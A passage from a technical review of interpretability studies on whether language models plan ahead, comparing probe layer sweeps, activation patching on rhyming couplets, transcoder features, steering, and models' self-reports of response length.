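| Dong and colleagues | length, steps | eight models, 7–8B | end of prompt and within responses | MLP | peak in middle layers, partial decline at the end |
| Shahout and colleagues | remaining length | Llama-3-8B | average of prompt states, then each response token | MLP | best at layers 10 to 15 of 32 |
| Merzouk and colleagues | remaining length | Qwen3-4B | each response token | linear | error falls through the middle third, then levels off |
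| Zhang and colleagues | final length | Qwen2.5-7B | first generated token | linear | readable from about layer 10 of 28 |
| Zhang and colleagues | length so far | Qwen2.5-7B | last generated token | linear | readable from layer 2 of 28 |
| Sheng and colleagues | thinking tokens | reasoning models, 1.5–32B | end of prompt | linear | improves with depth |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | correctness | six models, 7–70B | end of question | difference of averages | levels off around the middle |

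(Merzouk and colleagues cite Shahout and colleagues' best layers as 8 to 15, but the paper's text gives 10 to 15.)

Across the layer sweeps, probes for the length of the coming response generally do poorly at early layers, and much of the improvement comes between about a third and two thirds of the way through the network. Layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B is at 36% of its depth, and layers 10 to 15 of Llama-3-8B are at 31 to 47%. One would expect a model to have combined the words of a prompt into something like a topic or a task by about this depth, so the pattern is equally consistent with the model having planned its response and with it having understood the prompt well.

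A middle layer is also convenient for a server. Shahout and colleagues use layer 11, so the system can send that layer's hidden state to the CPU and predict the response's length there while the GPU processes the remaining layers.

### Why they disagree about the later layers

Probe performance declines over the second half of the network in Dong and colleagues' sweep, stays level in Merzouk and colleagues', and rises in Sheng and colleagues'. Several differences between the studies could explain these different trends.

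The numbers in the hidden states tend to get larger with depth because each layer adds to them. Sheng and colleagues train their probes with a penalty on large weights. If the entries of an early state are ten times smaller than those of a late one, the probe needs weights ten times larger to make the same prediction, and its penalty is ten times higher. Using the same penalty setting at every layer therefore gives late layers an advantage, which rescaling the states at each layer to the same size would remove.

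For an MLP probe, the effect can be the opposite. Shahout and colleagues trained the probes for all layers with the same learning rate, which may be too high for late-layer states with large entries. If so, the middle layers could look better partly because of how the probes were trained.

The rise in Sheng and colleagues' results may also come from the first word of the reasoning, which Liu and colleagues linked to the reasoning's length. The last layers have to encode this word, so a length probe can use it there even if earlier layers don't encode it.

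The layer at which a probe can predict response length also depends on which tokens it reads. Shahout and colleagues represent the prompt by the average over all its tokens. At layer 0, this average depends on how often each word appears in the prompt, so it can already predict length to some extent. A probe on the last token can use the same information only in later layers, after attention has moved it there.

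The current token can also make an attribute harder to read from early layers. Merzouk and colleagues probed the state at every token for the number of tokens remaining, and their probes did not do well in the early layers. Early states mostly encode which token it is, and this variation may hide the weaker signal about position from a linear probe. Zhang and colleagues could read from layer 2 the number of tokens so far, which helps to predict how many remain. However, they used only the last token of each response, which is usually the same end marker.

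### Reading all layers at once

The best probe in Merzouk and colleagues' sweep used all the layers together. Each single-layer probe had a higher error, and even in the upper third the error stayed at around 80 tokens. The model's structure offers an explanation. The state after layer j is

h(j) = h(0) + u(1) + u(2) + … + u(j)

where u(k) is what layer k adds. A linear probe on h(j) has to apply the same weights to every one of these additions. A probe on all layers can choose separate weights for each addition, because it can recover u(k) by subtracting h(k−1) from h(k).

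Suppose layer 12 writes an estimate of the length into one entry of the state, and layer 20 adds something unrelated to the same entry. A probe on layer 20 can read only the sum, but a probe on all layers can still isolate the original estimate. This could also explain why structure attributes become harder to predict in the final layers. The all-layer probe's advantage may be partly due to its larger number of weights, but these probes have plenty of training data, with hundreds of tokens from each of thousands of responses.

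This complicates Merzouk and colleagues' steering experiment, because the direction they used at each layer was that layer's part of a single probe trained on all layers. The weights for layer 8 are useful only when combined with the other layers' weights, and may not point in the direction that best predicts length at layer 8 alone. This may be one reason steering worked well at layer 24 but badly at layers 8 and 16. Steering with probes trained on each layer separately would test this explanation.

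### Readable at one layer, computed at another

A layer sweep shows which layers let a particular probe read an attribute at a particular position, but the model may have computed the attribute much earlier. For example, at the token that ends a maths problem, the model might have computed by layer 8 that the problem requires five steps. If attention copies this information to the last token of the prompt in layer 14, a sweep at the last token will show a jump in probe accuracy at layer 14, although that layer only copied the information. Finding where the model first computed the attribute requires sweeping over positions as well as layers.

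An attribute can also be present before a linear probe can read it. If the attribute depends on a combination of entries that no weighted sum can capture, an MLP probe can predict it as soon as those entries are in place, say at layer 8. A linear probe can't until a later layer, say layer 11, has combined them into a single entry. The attribute would therefore appear to emerge at different layers in two studies of the same model if one used an MLP probe and the other a linear probe.

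A layer sweep with an MLP probe can also make the opposite error and place the attribute too early. Early states may contain only information relevant to the attribute, such as the number of quantities in a maths problem, and the probe may use it to compute a prediction that the model itself never makes. For these reasons, Merzouk and colleagues' conclusion that the best layer depends on the setup seems more justified than Dong and colleagues' claim that different aspects of planning follow "distinct computational paths".

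### Picking the best layer

Reporting only the best layer from a sweep of 32 can make a probe look better than it is, because the highest score is probably partly due to luck. Anyone using the probe on new questions also has to choose the layer before seeing the results.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided this by not reusing the questions from their sweep. They also report results with the best layer chosen for each test dataset instead. The table shows the AUROC averaged over their six models.

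| Test questions | Layer chosen on TriviaQA | Best layer for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Simple calculations | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.62 |

They describe the scores at the fixed layer as very close to the best possible. This is true for cities and medals but not for the two kinds of maths question. On simple calculations, Llama-3.3-70B's AUROC is 0.835 at layer 76 and 0.979 at layer 32, a difference too large to be luck. The TriviaQA direction evidently works much better for arithmetic in the middle of this model than near its end.

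The improvement on GSM8K is more doubtful. The best layers for the six models are 2, 12, 12, 18, 20 and 32, with no clear pattern in relative depth. The layer 2 result is for Ministral-8B, which has 36 layers. The model has done so little processing by then that the hidden state probably reflects something simple, such as the length of the problem, rather than the model's chances of solving it.

The number of the best layer is also a poor summary of a sweep. When a probe's score levels off halfway through the model, tiny differences determine which of the later layers scores highest. On TriviaQA, the best layer ranges from 14 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B to 76 of 80 for Llama-3.3-70B, or from 44% to 95% of the depth, but this gap doesn't mean that the information becomes readable that much later in the larger model. The earliest layer that scores within, say, 0.01 of the best would be more informative.

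### Larger models

Dong and colleagues also tested whether larger models are easier to predict. They used ten chat models from four families:

- Llama-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters
- Llama-3, with 8 and 70 billion
- Qwen2, with 7 and 72 billion
- Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 32 and 72 billion

For each model, Dong and colleagues searched over layers and probe sizes, then measured how well the probes predicted response length on UltraChat and the animal in the response on TinyStories. Within each family, probes predicted better on larger models, but probes on a larger model could do worse than probes on a smaller one from another family. Dong and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture also influence planning.

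The comparison across model sizes excludes base models because the smaller ones can't fit many worked examples into their context, and the larger ones didn't follow the instructions when given the same prompts. It also excludes behaviour attributes because the larger models rarely gave wrong answers. If a model is right 95% of the time, collecting the 1,000 wrong answers needed for a balanced dataset of 2,000 responses takes 20,000 questions. Harder questions would produce more wrong answers from the large models, but the small ones might then get almost everything wrong. Using AUROC would have removed the need for a balanced dataset, although it still requires a reasonable number of wrong answers.

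The gains within families could mean that larger models plan more, but a larger model also understands the prompt better, so its hidden states contain better clues about what kind of response is likely. It may respond more consistently too. One could separate these explanations by using the 70-billion-parameter model's hidden states to predict the 7-billion-parameter model's responses. If those states predicted the responses better than the smaller model's own states did, the advantage would come from understanding the prompt.

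The search over layers and probe sizes also gives larger models more chances to score well by luck, since a model with 80 layers has 880 combinations and one with 32 layers has 352. This effect is small even if the researchers chose the best combination on the test set. If the scores had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 352 equally good probes would score about 0.09 too high, and the best of 880 about 0.10 too high.

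Differences between families may come from the correlation used to score length predictions. If a probe's errors are unrelated to its predictions, its correlation is

s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the predictions and e that of the errors. With e at 100 tokens, the correlation is 0.71 if s is 100 and 0.89 if s is 200. A family whose responses vary more in length can therefore score higher even if the predictions are no more precise. For stories, the four most common animals can differ between models, so the scores aren't strictly comparable either.

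Other studies give only weak support for an effect of size. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report the strongest and most consistent correctness signal for their largest model, Llama-3.3-70B. It has the highest AUROC on TriviaQA and Olympic medals, but the lowest on GSM8K and the second lowest on notable people. Its average AUROC over all six datasets is 0.75, the same as the 32-billion-parameter model's, while the four smaller models average between 0.72 and 0.74.

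Merzouk and colleagues found almost no difference between Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B in how well probes at the end of the prompt predicted response length on GSM8K. During the response, the error of the probe for remaining length was 38% of the constant-median baseline's for the larger model and 52% for the smaller one. They warn that this isn't a scaling trend, because the models come from different families. Sheng and colleagues' probes predicted the number of thinking tokens on competition problems well even for their smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

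## Whether the model uses or can report what the probe reads

A model may not use the information that a probe reads, or may use it without being able to report it. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing the hidden states, and testing whether it can report the information requires asking the model.

### What counts as planning

Dong and colleagues define a model as planning if its prompt states encode an attribute that the next token doesn't reveal. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) object in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that this definition is too broad. One of their examples is a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the model only has to add two each time.

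They require two things of a hidden representation of a future word or concept:

- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to produce that word later, after at least one other token.
- *Backward planning*: it also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for the planned one.

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

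Ma and Rui's stricter notion, the causally active state, resembles the first condition because it requires that replacing the state redirect the output. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan", which seems right for a result that rests on a probe alone.

### Rhyming couplets

Ma and Rui studied couplets because the first line determines how the second should end. For example, after "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night." They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and had models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families write new ones. They then used linear probes to predict the final word of the new line from hidden states at the last word of the first line ("fright"), the line break after it, and the first few tokens of the second line. The line break is the last token of the prompt, so its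 hidden state is the prompt-end state.

In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break did much better than probes on the tokens that follow, although those tokens are closer to the rhyme. For Gemma-3, the largest difference in accuracy between the line break and the first generated token grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion one. For Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the difference was not clearly above zero. (Each figure comes from the layer with the largest difference, which makes small values such as 0.11 look a little better than they are.)

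The final word came eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, probes at that distance did no better than guessing from token frequencies, so their success on couplets doesn't reflect a general property of hidden states.

But this control doesn't rule out that the probe relies on a clue in the prompt. Anyone who sees "fright" can guess "night" or "light". Probes on the rhyme word peaked in early layers, where the state contains little more than the word's identity. A surface baseline would predict the final word from the first line's last word alone, for example by looking up its most common partner in the training couplets. Ma and Rui raise a related concern, that the line break may collect information from the rhyme word that no later computation uses.

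### Replacing the hidden states

They tested this with activation patching, which has three steps:

1. Run the model on an altered prompt in which "fear" replaces "fright", and store the hidden state at one position after one layer.
2. Run the model on the original prompt, but overwrite the state at that position and layer with the stored one.
3. Let the model finish the second line, and check whether it now rhymes with "fear".

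In one successful case, the line ended "someone would appear". Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts and drew 20 completions per pair, so each rate below comes from 100 lines. The table covers the two largest models in each family and gives the share of lines that switched to the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the states of all layers at one position.

| Model | States replaced at the rhyme word | States replaced at the line break |
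|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The hidden states at the line break control the rhyme in only one of the 14 models, Gemma-3-27B. In the other 13, replacing those states redirected at most 7% of lines to a new rhyme. Control patches with zeros or with states from an unrelated sentence rarely produced the new rhyme, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the effect at the rhyme word.

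Patching one layer at a time shows where in Gemma-3-27B the change happens. A patch at the rhyme word after layer l affects the second line only if layers above l still read from that position. Such patches worked in the early layers and stopped working around layer 30 of 62. At about the same depth, patches at the line break began to work, and their rate peaked at 0.63 at layer 33. The 95% interval is wide (0.48 to 0.78) because the rates for the five prompt pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. Even so, the two results together are good evidence that the model moves the rhyme to the line break and afterwards reads it from there.

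Five attention heads seem to move most of the information from the rhyme word to the line break. A head is a part of an attention layer that copies information between positions. At the line break, three of the five give at least 95% of their attention to the rhyme word. Replacing the output of any single head had no effect, and replacing three had almost none. When the researchers replaced five and let only the information from the rhyme word change, 57% of lines switched, nearly as many as when they replaced the whole state at the best layer. Replacing random sets of heads had no effect.

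### How far the rhyme results limit probes

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe at the line break can predict the rhyme even though the model takes the rhyme from somewhere else. A probe's score also doesn't show at what size models start to use the information. Among the Gemma models, the probe's advantage at the line break grew steadily with size, but the effect of patching there was about zero up to 12 billion parameters and then jumped to 67%.

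A failed patch shows that the line break doesn't control the rhyme in ordinary use, but the model might rely on it if the rhyme word's states were unavailable. The original word is still in the prompt with its original states, so the model has two conflicting sources and apparently follows the word. The result also doesn't show that these models lack a plan, which could be stored at the rhyme word.

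Even Gemma-3-27B may not have chosen a particular word at the line break. The test counts any word that rhymes with "fear", so the patch may transfer only the sound, which comes from the prompt. The model might not pick a word such as "appear" until the end of the line. The prompt pairs listed in the paper also seem to supply the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so a planned rhyme could affect less of the line.

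The rhyme experiments all concern one task, in which a single word of the prompt constrains the answer. Response length usually depends on the whole request, so a model may well combine the relevant information at the end of the prompt and use it there. The experiments don't establish whether it does, but they show that a probe can't establish this either.

### Planned words that change an article

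Hanna and Ameisen found better evidence of planning over a very short distance. They asked five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer is "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model needs some information about the noun before writing it.

They looked for this information with transcoders. A transcoder imitates one feed-forward network of the model but has a much larger middle layer, here with 163,840 entries called features. For an input h, it computes

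z = f(W₁h + b₁)

and uses W₂z + b₂ as its estimate of the network's output. Here f is a simple nonlinear function, and the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ come from training. Training also pushes most entries of z to zero, so each active feature is easier to interpret. At the word "is", Qwen-3 14B had active features for "accountant", which in turn activated features that promote "an".

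The researchers then set the planning features to zero where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had failed. Zeroing made "an" less likely and multiplying made it much more likely, but neither had much effect on sentences that need "a". Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.

This satisfies both conditions, because the representation of "accountant" affects an earlier word. A second task, with sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", gave similar results. Since "is 1" is hardly a fixed phrase, this suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the model treating "an accountant" as a single unit.

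A simpler objection is that the "accountant" features might directly favour "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features but kept all other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through other features.

The number task also shows that a model can have information and fail to use it. Smaller models could work out the number, but this didn't affect their choice of verb, so they wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog". A third task, on Spanish articles, gave little evidence of planning because the models had few features for the upcoming noun.

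In these tasks, the model plans only one word past the next token. The attributes that Dong and colleagues predict appear much later, sometimes after hundreds of tokens, so the article results don't show that models plan those attributes.

### Longer plans in Qwen and Claude

Hanna and Ameisen also tested couplets, using 985 first lines. Qwen-3 14B produced a correct rhyme about 60% of the time. Its features suggest that it starts the second line with little planning. As the line nears its end, features that represent this position make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where it finds the rhyme sound. When they strengthened these features early in the line, all but the smallest model produced the rhyme more than two words too early.

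The researchers then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those of another rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from each new line and checked whether the remaining words made the new rhyme easier to produce. They found no such effect. While still being steered towards the new rhyme, the model produced it about as often after the words of the original line as after those of the new one.

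This fits Ma and Rui's finding that the Qwen3 models take the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Both results suggest that these models look up the rhyme when they need it.

Some features in Qwen-3 14B did influence the short phrase leading up to a word. Strengthening a feature for "night" in a children's story led the model to write that a girl saw a cat "in the night". Only about 10% of outputs from such interventions made sense, contained the word and had surrounding text adapted to fit it.

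In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found much longer plans in Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Hanna and Ameisen, changing a feature for "rabbit" changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Ma and Rui describe the same study as evidence that the plan moves to the line break, as in Gemma-3-27B.

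This is the clearest reported case of a model planning a whole line. But outside researchers can't repeat the experiment, because Claude's weights are not public. The Claude and Qwen studies also share an author, Emmanuel Ameisen. The Qwen results may differ because the models are too small, because they were trained differently, or because the rule for finding their rhyme features misses many of those features. Hanna and Ameisen favour size, since both kinds of planning improved from the smallest Qwen model to the largest. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B show that size alone can't explain where a model stores its rhyme.

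### An intervention on the animal task

The most direct test of Dong and colleagues' claim is in an appendix by Hanna and Ameisen, who repeated the story task with Qwen-3 models and Llama-3-8B. They took 1,000 opening sentences from TinyStories and trained an MLP probe with 64 hidden units. Unlike the original study, theirs used only states from the last token of the prompt.

For Llama-3-8B, the F1 score was 0.6 to 0.7, so a probe can decode the animal without states from the middle of responses. The score was high at every layer except the first. The peak at late layers that Dong and colleagues found for content attributes may therefore come from the later states in their data, or from differences between models. Two of the Qwen models scored near 0.6, and the others stayed below 0.5.

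The researchers then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. They replaced the first prompt's last-token states at all layers with the second prompt's and let the model write its sentence. If the prompt-end state determined the animal, the sentence should contain the second prompt's animal.

It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases for every model tested, though the intervention worked better for Llama-3-8B than for the Qwen models. In more than 70% of cases, the animal didn't change.

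These rates have no baseline from patching with an unrelated prompt, so part of the small effect may be chance. If so, the true effect is even smaller, which strengthens the conclusion that the model mostly doesn't get the animal from the prompt-end state, even though that state contains information about it. The model may work out the animal again from the opening sentence, which it can still attend to, or it may have stored a choice at an earlier position. The patch can't distinguish these possibilities.

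The responses show little sign of a plan. In one, Mia and her father are polishing a car when "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". The words before "fox" would fit a cat or a squirrel just as well, so even if the model had selected the fox in advance, that had no visible effect on those words.

### Measuring information without a probe

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that a probe's score is a poor measure of how much information a representation contains, because the score depends on how complicated the target is. This is separate from the familiar problem that a probe may learn the task itself.

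Their alternative, mutual information between compressed codes, can't show use either. With greedy decoding, all the prompt's hidden states together completely determine every later state. If S stands for the prompt's states and D for a later state, the mutual information before compression is

I(S; D) = H(D)

where H(D) is the entropy of D, its total uncertainty. The prompt's states would get the maximum possible score for every token of the response, planned or not. Any differences between tokens appear only because the compression discards information, so they depend partly on what it discards.

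Even so, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' comparisons suggest that how far ahead a model looks depends on the task. They trained models with the GPT-3 Small architecture. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the score for the tenth token after the first was about a fifth of the first token's score. When the task was to find a path through a network of numbered nodes, the score stayed high for later steps. For paths with two intermediate nodes, the prompt's codes contained more information about the second node than about the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal.

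Each network had two correct paths and one decoy. In models trained on ordinary next-token prediction, the prompt's codes shared 7.6 times as much information with the unchosen correct path as with the decoy. For longer paths, the ratio fell to 1.45. This comparison controls for clues in the text better than most, because the prompt describes all three paths and a summary of its text shouldn't favour the unchosen correct path over the decoy. The result suggests these models identify several possible answers before writing one, but it doesn't show how the identified paths affect the output.

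### What steering adds

The steering experiments on response length and reasoning length show that shifting the hidden states along a direction changes the output, which a probe alone cannot show. They leave open whether the model relies on that direction when it is not being steered.

An invented example shows how steering differs from interventions that could settle this. Suppose the state's component along a length direction is 1 for prompts that get short responses and 5 for those that get long ones. Three interventions could test its role:

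| Intervention | Short-response prompt | Long-response prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Steering (add 8) | 9 | 13 |
| Patching (exchange the values) | 5 | 1 |
| Ablation (set both to the average) | 3 | 3 |

Steering moves both values far outside their natural range, where the model may react in ways it normally wouldn't. Patching and ablation keep them within the range. If u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and m is the average component, ablation changes the state to

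h + (m − u · h) u

If the model relies on this component, ablating it should make the two responses more similar in length. If their lengths differ as much as before, the model must get the information elsewhere. Merzouk and colleagues say they would need patching and ablation experiments before they could claim that the model uses its length estimate.

Ma and Rui repeated their rhyme test with steering vectors, each 1.5 times the difference between the average states for two rhymes. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the line break in layers 30 to 40 produced the new rhyme in 85 to 95% of lines. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, steering at the line break had almost no effect, although the same method worked at the rhyme word. The negative results for these two models therefore don't depend on patching alone.

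### Asking the model

A model that has a plan might be able to report it. Dong and colleagues compared their probes with the models' own predictions of response length on UltraChat and of the animal on TinyStories. In separate runs, they asked the chat models to estimate, for example, how many tokens their answer would have. They showed the base models a few examples with the correct lengths. They then compared these estimates with the responses the models wrote.

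The base models' estimates were close to random guessing or worse, and the chat models did only slightly better. The probes were far more accurate, though the paper shows the scores only in a chart. Dong and colleagues conclude that models encode more information about their plans than they can "explicitly access during generation".

The comparison is too unfair to support this conclusion, because the probe learns from many labelled examples of this particular model's responses, while the chat model gets only an instruction. Estimating length in tokens is especially hard for the chat model, because its input doesn't normally show how its tokenizer divides text or how many tokens its answers usually have.

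Suppose three responses have 120, 220 and 420 tokens, and the model predicts 50, 100 and 200. Its average error is about 137 tokens, worse than the 100 tokens from always predicting the median. But doubling each estimate and adding 20 gives the exact lengths, so the estimates contained all the information and only their scale was wrong. Fitting such a correction on the probe's training data would make the comparison with the probe fairer.

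The ranking of the estimates may also be more useful than their values. Merzouk and colleagues cite a 2023 system by Zheng and colleagues in which a model writes an estimate of its response length and the server uses the estimate to group requests.

Asking the model which animal its story will feature may change the animal it chooses, because the question is a different prompt from the request to write the story. If the model normally chooses the animal only while writing, it has no plan to report. The model can also name any animal, while the probe only has to choose among four, so a reasonable answer such as "horse" would always count as wrong if horses weren't among the four.

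In Yan and colleagues' tests, a small model given only the prompts ranked Llama-3.1-8B's response lengths quite well. A trained text classifier might therefore also beat the model's stated estimates, so the probe's advantage over those estimates doesn't have to come from information about the model's plans found only in its hidden states.

A better test would fine-tune a copy of the model to output the length or the animal, using the same prompts and labels as the probe. If the copy then matched the probe, the earlier gap came from a lack of training on the task. If it still did much worse, the claim that the model can't access the information would be more convincing.

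Levy and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of a model to predict the original, which shows that this kind of training is feasible. But the forecaster reads a complete run before predicting, so it doesn't test what the model could report from the prompt alone.

A model that correctly predicts attributes of its own responses could be relying on clues in the prompt, unless it predicts them better than an equally capable second model trained on the same responses.

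### Judging candidate answers

A similar gap appears when the model judges an answer instead of predicting one. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies planning, meaning finding actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal. In one experiment, Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters received a candidate answer to a planning question, such as a list of the facts that change after an action. A linear probe predicted from the hidden states whether the candidate was valid, and the model stated its own judgement.

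The probe was right 66% of the time and the model 50%. In 32.0% of cases, the probe was right and the model wrong, and in 18.0% both were wrong. These figures determine the other two cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 34% | 32% |
| Probe wrong | 16% | 18% |

Huang and colleagues call the 32% "externalization failures", meaning that the model fails to express a correct internal judgement. But the rate would be about 33% (0.66 × 0.50) even if the internal and expressed judgements were independent, so it adds little information beyond the difference in accuracy.

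That difference is again between a trained probe and a model that, as far as the paper's main text shows, wasn't trained on the task. If half of the candidates were valid, the models' judgements were also no better than guessing, which may reflect the format more than what the models can express. In yes-or-no versions of the same paper's planning tasks, accuracy on questions about what an action changes was about 85%, close to the probe's 88% on the same kind of task. The questions weren't identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

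The experiment also differs from Dong and colleagues' because its probe checks whether a candidate answer already in the prompt is valid, whereas theirs predicts what the model will write. The result suggests that probing hidden states can give better judgements than asking the model, but it isn't evidence that models have plans for their responses that they can't report.
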